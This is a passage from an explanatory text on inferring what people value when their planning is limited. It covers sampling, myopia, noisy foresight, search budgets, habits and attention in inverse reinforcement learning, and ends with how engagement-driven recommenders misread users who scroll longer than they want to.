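Some evidence suggests that people plan like this. The textbook cites Zhang (2013), in which an update-myopic model fitted people's choices well in simple tasks similar to the chocolate example. In those tasks, a person can try any option immediately. The restaurant example is harder because the person has to go somewhere before they can learn anything, so the good fit in simpler tasks doesn't show that people make the same mistake there.

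### A gamble worth 1.5

Myopic people can still calculate averages correctly within their horizon. Real people often can't, and may imagine a few ways that things could turn out instead. A sampling model replaces the expected utility of an action with an average over n imagined outcomes:

estimated utility = (U(o₁) + U(o₂) + … + U(oₙ))/n

Each outcome o comes to mind with its true probability. As n grows, the estimate approaches the true expected utility.

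Suppose a person can choose between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 15. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is the better choice. Someone who imagines a single outcome pictures a win, and so takes the gamble, only 10% of the time. Someone who imagines five outcomes takes it if at least one is a win, because one win in five gives an average of 3. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten imagined outcomes, one win still gives an average of 1.5, and the probability of taking the gamble rises to 65%.

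An observer who assumes exact expectations and noisy rationality will attribute these choices to the person's values. The last two columns of the table give the value this observer would infer for the prize, if a sure 1 is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The true value is 15.

| Outcomes imagined | Takes the gamble | Inferred value of the prize, α = 1 | Inferred value of the prize, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
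| 1 | 10% | −12.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 41% | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 65% | 16.2 | 10.6 |

With α = 1, the observer concludes that the person who imagines one outcome places a negative value on winning. A higher α makes the estimates less absurd, but no α can raise the estimates in the first two rows above 10, because the person turns down the gamble more than half the time. The estimate of 16.2 is close to the truth only because a person who imagines ten outcomes happens to be about as unreliable in this choice as a noisily rational person with α = 1.

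If the amounts were in pounds, an economist might give a more familiar explanation, that the person is risk-averse and values £15 less than ten times as much as £1. To test this, suppose the same person can pay £1 to insure against a 10% chance of losing £15. A risk-averse person would pay, but someone who imagines a single outcome pictures no loss 90% of the time, so they would usually decline. Declining would rule out ordinary risk aversion, but it wouldn't prove that the person is sampling, because an observer could also fit both choices by assuming that the person avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses.

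Changing the size of the prize is a better test. A noisily rational person becomes more likely to gamble as the prize grows. A person who imagines five outcomes takes the gamble 41% of the time for any prize above 5, whether it is 15 or 1,000, because a single imagined win is always enough to make the gamble seem worthwhile. Because this rate stays the same, even an observer with the correct model could infer only that the person values the prize at more than 5, unless the person also faced gambles with better odds or larger sure alternatives.

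Imagining more outcomes doesn't steadily improve the person's choices either. They take the gamble 77% of the time with 14 outcomes but only 49% with 16, because one win in 16 gives an average just below 1, so they need to imagine two wins. An observer therefore can't infer the number of imagined outcomes directly from how often someone chooses well.

### Why extreme outcomes come to mind

The models so far assume that people imagine outcomes in proportion to how often they really occur. People who worry about plane crashes don't seem to do this. In *Overrepresentation of extreme events in decision making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that thinking too often about extreme outcomes is a good strategy for someone who can imagine only a few. They call this strategy utility-weighted sampling.

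In a simple version, an outcome comes to mind with a probability proportional to

true probability × |utility − average utility|

In the gamble above, winning has a true probability of 0.1 and is 13.5 away from the average of 1.5, and multiplying the probability by the distance gives 1.35. Losing has a true probability of 0.9 and is 1.5 away from the average, which also gives 1.35. Because the two products are equal, the person imagines winning half the time. To compensate, they give each imagined win 0.2 times its normal weight (0.1/0.5) and each imagined loss 1.8 times its normal weight (0.9/0.5).

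With one imagined outcome, this person takes the gamble 50% of the time, compared with 10% under plain sampling. With five, the figures are 81% and 41%. But if the prize were 8, the gamble would be worth only 0.8, and a person who imagined one outcome would still wrongly take it half the time. That mistake loses 0.2, compared with 0.5 for wrongly refusing the first gamble. Across the two gambles together, utility-weighted sampling does better than plain sampling.

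Because this person takes both gambles half the time, an observer who assumes exact expectations infers that each gamble is worth the same as the sure 1, which would make each prize worth 10. The observer now underestimates the prize of 15 and overestimates the prize of 8. An observer who assumes plain sampling would also go wrong, since someone with a plain sample of six or seven outcomes would also take the first gamble about half the time. A model therefore has to specify how people imagine outcomes as well as how many they imagine.

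### What it costs a person to plan

The cut-off C and the sample size n are fixed limits, but most people can think further ahead if they have a reason to. Another approach assigns a penalty to each step of thinking and assumes that people stop when more thought isn't worth it. In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer these penalties for individual people.

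Researchers needed to observe planning, which usually can't be seen. They built on a task called Mouselab-MDP, in which a person chooses a route through a network of locations with hidden gains and losses. Before setting off, the person can click on locations to reveal what is there. The clicks show which parts of the future the person is considering, and in what order.

The researcher sets the gains and losses, which reverses the usual problem. The value of the outcomes is known, and the observer must infer how much the person dislikes working them out. Suppose the effort of looking m steps ahead counts as a loss of 1 + 0.5m, and what the person might learn is worth 2.8. They will look up to three steps ahead, since looking four ahead would bring the loss to 3. If the stakes double and the information is worth 5.6, they will look up to nine steps ahead. An observer who had inferred a fixed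 limit of three from the first case would underestimate the second by six steps.

Felso and colleagues report tentative evidence that people who find it harder to consider future outcomes also show more present bias and act more often without planning. Someone who seems to care only about the present may therefore simply find it hard to think about the future. The researchers propose testing whether this difficulty causes the bias.

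*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) tested the method more thoroughly. A model with several kinds of planning cost explained people's clicks better than simpler models did. In an experiment that manipulated people's planning costs, the method reliably recovered the cost of looking further ahead for about 70% of them. This was an unusually direct check, because the experiment changed the quantity that the method was supposed to measure. The method didn't reliably recover that cost for the remaining 30% or so, even though the task was designed to make planning visible.

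The costs didn't predict people's scores on questionnaires about their planning habits, life satisfaction or psychiatric symptoms, although exploratory analyses found several small correlations. The questionnaires could be the problem, since Felso notes that people may want to look good or may have little insight into how they plan. Or a cost measured from clicks on a map could have little to do with how someone plans a career or a budget. Felso leaves open whether the costs are stable traits and whether they vary with context.

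Even an accurate measurement would leave open what the person values. If thinking ahead is unpleasant, the person wants to avoid it, and choosing without much planning may be the best they can do. An assistant that planned for them would spare them most of that unpleasantness, so it should look for the route they would choose if thinking ahead took no effort. The same clicks can therefore support different advice, depending on whether the person or the assistant will do the planning.

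### Patient people who seem impatient

Limited foresight can look exactly like impatience. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) describe a driver who sees a pothole ahead, thinks it is small, and realises too late that it is large. The driver misjudged the pothole's size rather than caring less about the bump because it was in the future. They prove that a person who values the future exactly as much as the present, but can't see it clearly, will on average act like a hyperbolic discounter.

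In their model, a person thinks about an event t steps away whose true utility is u. They can't see u, but imagining the event gives them a signal:

s = u + noise

The noise averages zero, and its variance, v × t, grows in proportion to the delay t. The person also knows roughly what such events are usually like. For instance, trips to Philadelphia have a typical utility of μ and vary around it with variance w.

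A sensible person combines the two. When the signal is clear they rely on it, and when it is noisy they fall back on what is typical. If both the noise and the variation between trips follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of

μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = w/(w + vt)

Dividing the top and bottom of D(t) by w gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k = v/w

The signal equals u on average, so if the typical event has a utility of zero, the average estimate is u/(1 + kt). This is the hyperbolic discount formula, although the person doesn't discount. Estimates of distant events shrink because the person correctly trusts unclear signals less. Noise alone would make those estimates erratic, but not smaller on average.

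With k = 1, this person on average switches from the later $110 to the earlier $100 as the payments approach, like the hyperbolic discounter described above. They switch because they can see the nearer payment more clearly.

The result also implies that people discount less when they imagine more outcomes. Averaging n independent signals divides the variance of the noise by n, so k becomes k/n. A person with k = 1 who imagined tomorrow's $110 once would value it at $55 on average, and one who imagined it ten times would value it at $100, the same as $100 today. Someone who imagined it more than ten times would wait for the $110. Gabaix and Laibson similarly predict that people will seem more patient if they have more time to think, more experience of the choice or fewer distractions.

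The exact hyperbolic shape depends on noise that grows in proportion to the delay. If the noise grows in some other way, distant events still get less weight, but along a different curve. The model's predictions also differ from those of ordinary discounting when the typical event isn't worth zero. In an example from Gabaix and Laibson, the typical event is worth μ = 1, and k = 0.1. An event with a utility of −1 then seems, on average, worth 0 at 10 steps away and 0.5 at 30 steps away. Ordinary discounting can't make a distant chore seem good, only less bad. This may be why people agree to give talks next spring that they would refuse to give tomorrow.

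Whether someone wants to commit in advance can also help distinguish hyperbolic discounting from noisy foresight. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter will pay to restrict their later choices because they expect to choose badly. Someone with noisy foresight wants to keep their options open because they expect to know more later. But a naive hyperbolic discounter doesn't want to commit either, so seeing someone turn down a gym contract does little to show whether they are a naive discounter or have noisy foresight.

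Changing what a person knows should better distinguish noisy foresight from a real preference for the present, because information improves foresight but shouldn't change the preference. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. They also cite Liebman and Luttmer, who taught older workers about the benefits of claiming Social Security later. A year afterwards, early retirement was four percentage points lower.

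These results suggest that some apparent impatience comes from poor foresight, but they don't show how much. Lessons about retirement may change what people want as well as what they know. Distraction could also make people seem impatient by weakening their self-control, as a two-system model would predict. Gabaix and Laibson expect noisy foresight to exist alongside real impatience and present bias, so an observer may have to work out how much of one person's k comes from each.

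Skalse and Abate showed that different utility functions can produce identical behaviour in a discounter of a known type. When a person may have trouble imagining the future, an observer can know the utility of every outcome and still not know whether the person is discounting. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may want money sooner, and an assistant should then help them get it. Or they may care equally about both days but be unable to picture tomorrow, and the assistant should then explain what they would gain by waiting. With the same k, both people make the same choices on average.

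## Planners with limited search and limited attention

Most people can plan a walk to the corner shop but lose track three moves into a chess problem. A fixed cut-off or sample size doesn't explain this difference. Noisy rationality doesn't explain it either, because it implies that people rarely make mistakes with serious consequences. Beginners at chess often make blunders that lose the game, because such blunders are hard to foresee.

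Some researchers therefore model how a person searches for a plan. They limit how long the search can run, or how much of the world the person considers, so that mistakes happen when a problem needs more thought than the person gives it.

### A key in the wrong door

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze containing three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem picks up a key and opens the first door on the way to it, without first collecting two other keys they need. They can no longer reach the gem, but someone watching can still guess which one they wanted.

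In the model, the player plans by examining possible future states of the maze, usually the most promising first. A state is more promising when the number of steps needed to reach it, plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, is small. The player examines a limited number of states, then follows a partial plan towards a promising one. They plan again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. This player at least heads in what looks like the right direction, whereas a myopic player with a short cut-off would see no reward within reach and have no reason to go anywhere.

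The search budget follows a negative binomial distribution. It is the number of successes before the r-th failure in a series of trials that each succeed with probability q. With the values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly use, r = 2 and q = 0.95, the player examines 38 states on average. Suppose the player must examine 60 states to discover that opening the door is a mistake. The budget falls short of 60 about 82% of the time, so a player who wants the blue gem will usually open the door.

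If all three gems were equally likely beforehand, and players who want either of the other gems would open it 10% of the time, the probability that the player wants the blue gem rises to 80%. An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out the blue gem, because a perfect planner who wanted it would never make it unreachable.

There are far too many possible plans to compute this sum exactly, so the method uses a particle filter, which tracks a limited number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis combines a goal with a partial plan the player might have formed. When the player moves, hypotheses that fit the move gain weight and the others lose it. From time to time, the filter drops the weakest hypotheses and copies the strongest. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it, which saves a lot of computation.

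In the failed attempt, the filter still treats all three gems as possible goals when the player picks up the first key. The red gem becomes unlikely when the player walks past its door, and the blue gem becomes clearly the most likely goal when the player opens the wrong door.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on this maze and three other puzzles: a taxi collecting a passenger, lettered blocks stacked to spell a word, and a series of attacks on computer servers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the correct goal first after seeing three quarters of the moves.

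| Puzzle | Possible goals | Limited search | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality, told in advance which states matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Blocks | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

The 33% and the 5% are what guessing would achieve. Standard methods work out the best action in every state before they start, and the server puzzle has about 10³⁰ states, so the calculation never produced a useful result. The last column shows the results when the researchers supplied the noisy-rationality method with the states the player would visit, so that it could concentrate on those. It then ranked the correct goal first more often than the limited-search method in all four puzzles, although in three of them it gave that goal a lower probability. Much of the limited-search method's advantage was therefore speed. The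 data also somewhat favored that method, because its own model of a player generated the imperfect attempts.

The comparison with people favours limited search more clearly. Eight people watched ten attempts, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the player's goal during each one. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-search method and at 0.51 with those of noisy rationality, even though the latter had advance information. In one attempt, the player fetched a key, then turned back for another. The human observers switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one, but the noisy-rationality method still favoured yellow because it assumes random slips, which make undoing a step fairly likely.

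The eight-person study is a pilot, and it shows only that observers agree with the model. In a better check, five people played the puzzles themselves, so the researchers could compare the inferred goals with the players' real ones. The method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time with the blocks.

The method picks a goal from a list and doesn't measure how much the player would give up for it. Later work has at least removed the list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), an observer who sees the letter i placed on the letter n can propose "pink" as the goal without having considered it before. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar approach to robots that learn from a few demonstrations, and represents each goal as a short program with ordered subgoals and constraints.

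### How long people search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the average search budget in advance. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, have the observer infer it. In their example, a person in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is just as close but the route to it is harder to work out, and the person goes to the blue one.

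The two mazes have the same rewards at the same distances, so noisy rationality treats them as the same choice and can't explain the switch. A limited search explains it: the person prefers orange but couldn't find the way. A helper who understood this would give them a hint at the start, such as "go right", instead of sending them to the blue star.

The model treats each person's budget β as a hidden quantity and averages over it:

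P(action | person) = Σ P(β | person) × P(action | utilities, β)

Rerunning the search for every possible β would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which give a usable answer whenever they stop. For example, a search that goes one level deeper each round has already produced the answers for levels 1 to 19 by the time it reaches level 20.

The first test used five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these search depths almost perfectly, while a noisy-rationality model found no significant differences between the agents. The method also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-rationality model.

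But 44% isn't high for a method that uses the correct model of the agent. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits, though some may reflect randomness in the agents' choices. If their explanation is right, the method was much more accurate at inferring how far each agent could see than at inferring what the agent wanted.

The other two tests used real people but didn't try to infer what they valued. One was a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple", but a speaker who thinks about the listener may notice that another patch is more purple and say "blue" instead. Here the budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. In 46,994 rounds of play, the method inferred that speakers went beyond literal descriptions only when the colours were hardest to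 tell apart. The weakest pairs of players seemed entirely literal, and stronger pairs were a mixture.

These budgets make sense, but they hardly improved the predictions. A purely literal model identified the speaker's colour 83.3% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a model with budgets that varied by skill and 82.7% for one with budgets that varied by difficulty.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player explores before moving. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The time result is the most convincing, because players with more time can search for longer. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, slightly more than the 43.8% predicted by a model that adjusted a different part of the search.

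The link between the inferred search budget and ratings is harder to interpret. Jacob and colleagues learned one way of evaluating positions from about six million human moves and used it for every player. If a strong player judges positions better at a glance, the model can represent this only as a longer search. The inferred budget therefore partly measures skill, and may not measure how much the player thought.

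### Taking the route you already know

People also save effort by reusing plans that have worked before. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone crossing a city who considers walking or taking a taxi but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. If this person takes a taxi, an observer shouldn't conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

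In one model, a person chooses between single actions and ready-made routines, which planning researchers call options. The usual noisy-rationality formula applies to whole routines as well as single actions. The observer sees only the actions taken, so has to add up the probabilities of every combination of routines and single actions that could have produced them.

Suppose a taxi driver works just to the right of a place called B. To reach B, they drive to work by habit and then go one block left. An observer unaware of the habit might infer that the driver likes the streets on this detour. Cundy and Filan simulated such a driver in a small grid where some streets were more pleasant than others. The standard method gave the driver's true preferences a lower probability as it received data from more trips. The hierarchical model gave them a probability of 0.55 even when it also had to infer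 the routines, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard model.

They then used records of thousands of Wikispeedia games, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The observer sees the first few clicks and has to choose between the player's target and another article the same number of links away. Including routines such as "get to the United States page" raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model fitted the games best with about 150 familiar pages. This is one of the few tests with real people and a known right answer. The gain was modest, though, and an earlier method did better using hand-designed features that drew heavily on the articles' text.

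The number of possible explanations also grows quickly. If a route passes five landmarks and the person could have set off for each one from any of ten places, there are 100,000 ways to divide the route into routines.

### Making the best use of a limited mind

Habits, short searches and literal descriptions all lead to mistakes, but people without them would have to think much more. Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of their limited time, memory and attention. A resource-rational person chooses the way of thinking that maximises the expected utility of the resulting action minus a penalty for the thinking involved. The utility-weighted sampling described above is one example.

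Noisy rationality can itself be resource-rational. Cundy and Filan cite a result by Ortega and Braun from 2013, which treats deliberation as a shift from initial inclinations towards better choices. If p₀(a) is the initial probability of an action and p(a) its probability after deliberation, the person maximises

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/α) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first part is the expected utility, and the second is the penalty for moving away from p₀. The best p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) × exp(αU(a)), which is noisy rationality if the person starts out indifferent.

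For example, take two options worth 1 and 0, with α = 1. Flipping a coin gives an average of 0.50 with no penalty. Always finding the better option gives 1 but carries a penalty of 0.69, leaving 0.31. The best strategy is to choose the better option 73% of the time, which gives 0.73 with a penalty of 0.11, leaving 0.62. The person is still wrong 27% of the time because avoiding those errors would increase the penalty by more than the gain.

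Under this formula, however, spotting a difference of 1 takes as much effort in a café as in a chess endgame. Different assumptions about effort lead to different patterns of mistakes, so an observer can't use resource rationality to predict behaviour without specifying those assumptions. A sceptic could add that we could call almost any behaviour optimal if we were free to choose them.

Researchers can answer the sceptic by looking for evidence of the costs that doesn't come from the choices they are supposed to explain. Mark Ho and colleagues did this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021). They proposed that people planning a route form a simplified version of the problem, called a construal, that leaves out details not worth keeping in mind. They called this theory value-guided construal. They registered their predictions in advance, then tested what people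 had noticed and could remember about the obstacles in a maze. The theory helped explain both.

Some models of limited planning are not resource-rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the search budget as random, so a player may think hard about a trivial step and rush an irreversible one. Jacob and colleagues infer the budget from data. The inferred budget may be larger where thinking helps more, as it was against stronger chess opponents, but the model doesn't require this.

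### Ice, cones and parked cars

Drivers can't attend to everything on the road, and some of them overlook the same kinds of thing again and again. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use value-guided construal to infer such habits from the way a simulated driver drives. The driver picks a set of objects, C, and plans as if nothing else were there. The value of representing the situation s in this way is

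VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) + Cost(C)

Here π_C is the best policy for a world that contains only the objects in C, and V(s, π_C) is how well that policy does on the real road. Cost(C) is minus the number of objects in C, so each object the driver keeps in mind carries a penalty of 1.

A purely resource-rational driver would care only about VOR. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias term, H:

P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

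H adds up a weight λ for each object in C, with separate weights for ice, cones and parked cars. A positive weight means the driver tends to notice that kind of object even when it doesn't matter, and a negative weight means they tend to overlook it. Such a habit may come from experience. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota probably watches for ice more than someone from southern California.

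In the simulated road, hitting a cone costs 10. Hitting a parked car costs 100 and ends the trip, which also forfeits the 100 for arriving. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. Suppose one patch of ice lies between cones and another between parked cars, and that driving around either patch costs 2. If the driver has noticed the cones and cars, overlooking the first patch loses 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 on average, and overlooking the second loses 0.4 × 200 − 2 = 78. After subtracting 1 for the effort of keeping each patch in mind, the chances of noticing them are as follows:

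| Weight on ice | Notices the ice between cones | Notices the ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | almost always |
| −10 | 0.01% | almost always |
| −100 | almost never | almost never |

A driver with a moderate bias therefore makes minor mistakes but avoids serious ones, and only a very strong bias puts them in danger. Banerjee and colleagues show the same pattern in their own example, where a driver with a weight of −10 crosses one patch and avoids another, and a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both.

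To test whether an observer could recover these weights, they simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50. Each driver made five trips in each of 25 scenarios. The observer couldn't see which objects a driver was attending to, so the method averaged over every possible set of them and searched for the weights that made the trips most probable. It recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less well.

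The trips reveal little about the bias. If a parked car is in the way, failing to notice it loses the driver about 200, so no weight between −50 and 50 will make the driver overlook it. If the car isn't in the way, noticing it doesn't change the route. An observer learns most about a habit of attention from cases where it matters a little, and the habits that matter most would be the hardest to detect until they became extreme.

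Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could compensate for ignoring attention. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a weight of −10 on ice, on a road with two icy patches between cones. They gave the standard method the true rewards and let it add a liking for ice, or for ice between cones, and adjust the discount rate and the amount of noise. The simulated driver crossed both patches about equally often, but the best-fitting standard model predicted a driver who mostly crossed the first, avoided the second, and sometimes never reached the goal. A method that could give every square of the road its own reward might have matched the routes better, but only by attributing false preferences to the driver.

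A final test used ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The dataset gives the positions of vehicles but not the drivers' actions, so a neural network trained in a simulator did the driving. To represent limited attention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. When the visible vehicle was behind the network's car, the network drove straight for its destination and crashed.

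The 215 simulated drivers differed in how their chance of noticing a vehicle depended on its direction, its heading and whether it was approaching. The method reliably recovered these tendencies from 80 trips per driver, about 12 minutes of driving.

No human drove in these tests, and the observer was always given the driver's utility function. Banerjee and colleagues used the same model to generate the behaviour and to interpret it. They therefore showed that the weights can be recovered from behaviour if the model is true, but not that real drivers behave this way. They also assume that a driver keeps the same objects in mind for the whole trip, but a real driver would presumably notice a car that suddenly pulled out.

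### Inferring limits and values together

These methods differ in what they infer and what they take for granted:

| Method | What it infers | What it takes as known | Tests with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | The goal and partial plans | The possible goals and typical search budget | Five players, two puzzles |
| Jacob and colleagues | Search budgets, and utilities in the mazes | The search algorithm, and in chess the value of positions | Colour games and chess |
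| Cundy and Filan | Preferences or a target, and sometimes routines | How noisy the person's choices are | Wikispeedia |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Biases of attention | The utility function | None |

Learning what people value is hard when both their values and their limits are unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which acquiring information has a cost. The observer looks for a reward function and an information cost that together explain people's choices.

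An easy task won't reveal a person's limits, so the choice of task matters. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated people who planned one, two or three steps ahead in Mouselab-MDP, the clicking task described above. When the routes were only two steps long, the clicks gave no information about how far ahead the simulated people planned. With six-step routes, the method identified the right planning horizon 72% of the time. The researchers set the rewards themselves, and having to infer those too would make the problem harder.

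Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred both people's reward functions and how far ahead they plan from their behaviour in two tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a simulated road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model contains several planners with the same reward function, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. A separate component identifies which planner best matches the person in each situation. The table shows how often each method predicted the person's next action in episodes not used for training.

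| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight improved the predictions, and letting it vary with the situation improved them further. Simple copying still predicted best, but it doesn't infer any values.

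The inferred depths are less trustworthy. On the highway, the model estimated how much each person's planning depth changed when another car was near. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model from a different random start, the agreement between the two sets of estimates was only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. On the road-crossing task, people whose depth varied less reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task scores.

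The inferred values barely changed. The new method's reward function had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the standard one for crossing the road and 0.86 for overtaking. Two runs of the new method correlated with each other only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Perhaps limited foresight doesn't distort the inferred values much in these tasks, or both methods distort them in the same way. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of what the participants valued, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. Their method learns the reward function first, giving every planning depth equal weight, and only then estimates how far ahead each person was looking, so its estimate of a person's foresight can't change its estimate of what that person values.

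## Social media users who scroll longer than they want to

Researchers who study phone use can partly check the values they infer, which Kim and colleagues couldn't do. They can ask people in advance how long they would like to spend on an app, offer them a way to stick to that time, and observe what they do.

Social media companies already infer preferences from the behaviour of billions of people. Their ranking algorithms mainly show users the posts they are most likely to engage with, by clicking, replying, sharing or just watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Ranking posts this way treats engagement with a post as evidence that the user wants to see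 it.

Suppose someone wants to spend 20 minutes on an app each evening but usually spends 50. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer that the last half-hour was worth more to them than sleep, or whatever else they gave up. A recommender that maximises time spent will then look for posts that keep them there for 60 minutes. They will be glad to have seen some of these posts, while others will just make it hard to stop. Unlike the observer in the diner example, who left the restaurants as they were, a recommender changes what is on offer, so its mistake can make the temptation stronger.

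### When a longer visit is worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. The paper assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any failure comes from misreading them, not from pursuing profit.

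As in Peysakhovich's model, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. Here the impulsive system acts first. If a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. Three numbers describe a feed:

- p, its moreishness, is the probability that a post makes the impulsive system want another.
- q, its span, is the probability after each post that the reflective system is still interested.
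- v is the average value of a post to the reflective system while that interest lasts.

Each post also uses up time that the user could have spent on something else, which we can value at 1. The reflective system wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − 1 from each. After that it gains nothing more, but the impulsive system keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these loses 1. Therefore:

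posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The reflective system is sophisticated, so it foresees the extra scrolling and doesn't open the app if the visit would have a negative value. The following table compares four feeds:

| Feed | p | q | v | Posts viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
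| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 20 | 4 |

If a platform tried the "harder to stop" feed and the "interesting for longer" feed, visits would grow from 10 posts to 14 with either one. The platform could not tell from the length of visits that the first feed left the user 4 units worse off and the second left them 2 units better off.

If the platform keeps making the first of these feeds more moreish, visits grow to 15 posts, at which point they are worth nothing to the user. If they grew any longer, the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement always gives the user a value of exactly zero. This would surprise a platform that trusted engagement, because its heaviest users would be the ones about to leave.

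Engagement with a padded feed can mislead even when users aren't impulsive. Such a feed resembles a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. According to a theorem in the paper, if the most engaging feed isn't the most valuable one, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable one or have a longer span and a lower value per post.

Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. Suppose that v rises with p as v = 1.5 + 0.4p, and q stays at 0.90. The value of a visit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.9. This user would be slightly worse off on a platform that removed everything moreish than on one that kept some of it.

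### What a platform could observe

The simplest remedy is to ask users how they feel about the time they just spent. If changes that lengthen visits also lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement.

The platform has to compare different feeds, though. In the "harder to stop" feed, the formulas imply that a visit of 14 posts is worth about 0 on average and a visit of 30 posts about 4.4. The longest visits are mostly those in which the reflective system stayed interested for a long time. The feed's moreishness still removed four-fifths of the value of the average visit, but someone who looked only at this feed could miss that and conclude that long visits are good for people.

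The platform could also ask people how many posts they want to view. In the same feed, they want to view 10 posts but view 14, so the 4 extra posts equal p/(1 − p) and p is 0.8. Or it could count how many people open the app. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the feed is probably becoming more moreish, because people with better alternatives stop coming first.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest inserting breaks. Someone who is still interested will carry on after a break, while someone who is only scrolling on impulse gets a chance to leave. Autoplay instead makes it easier to keep watching, so if it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on knowing how breaks and autoplay affect people, which Kleinberg and colleagues concede behavioural data alone can't establish. For example,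 a user who leaves at a break might just find it annoying.

### Paying people to use their phones less

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song collected evidence of this kind from about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and followed them from spring to summer 2020. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day.

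The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants a temporary payment of $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They announced the payment three weeks before it began. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants the option of setting daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Some participants could override a limit after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. Setting a limit was voluntary and unpaid.

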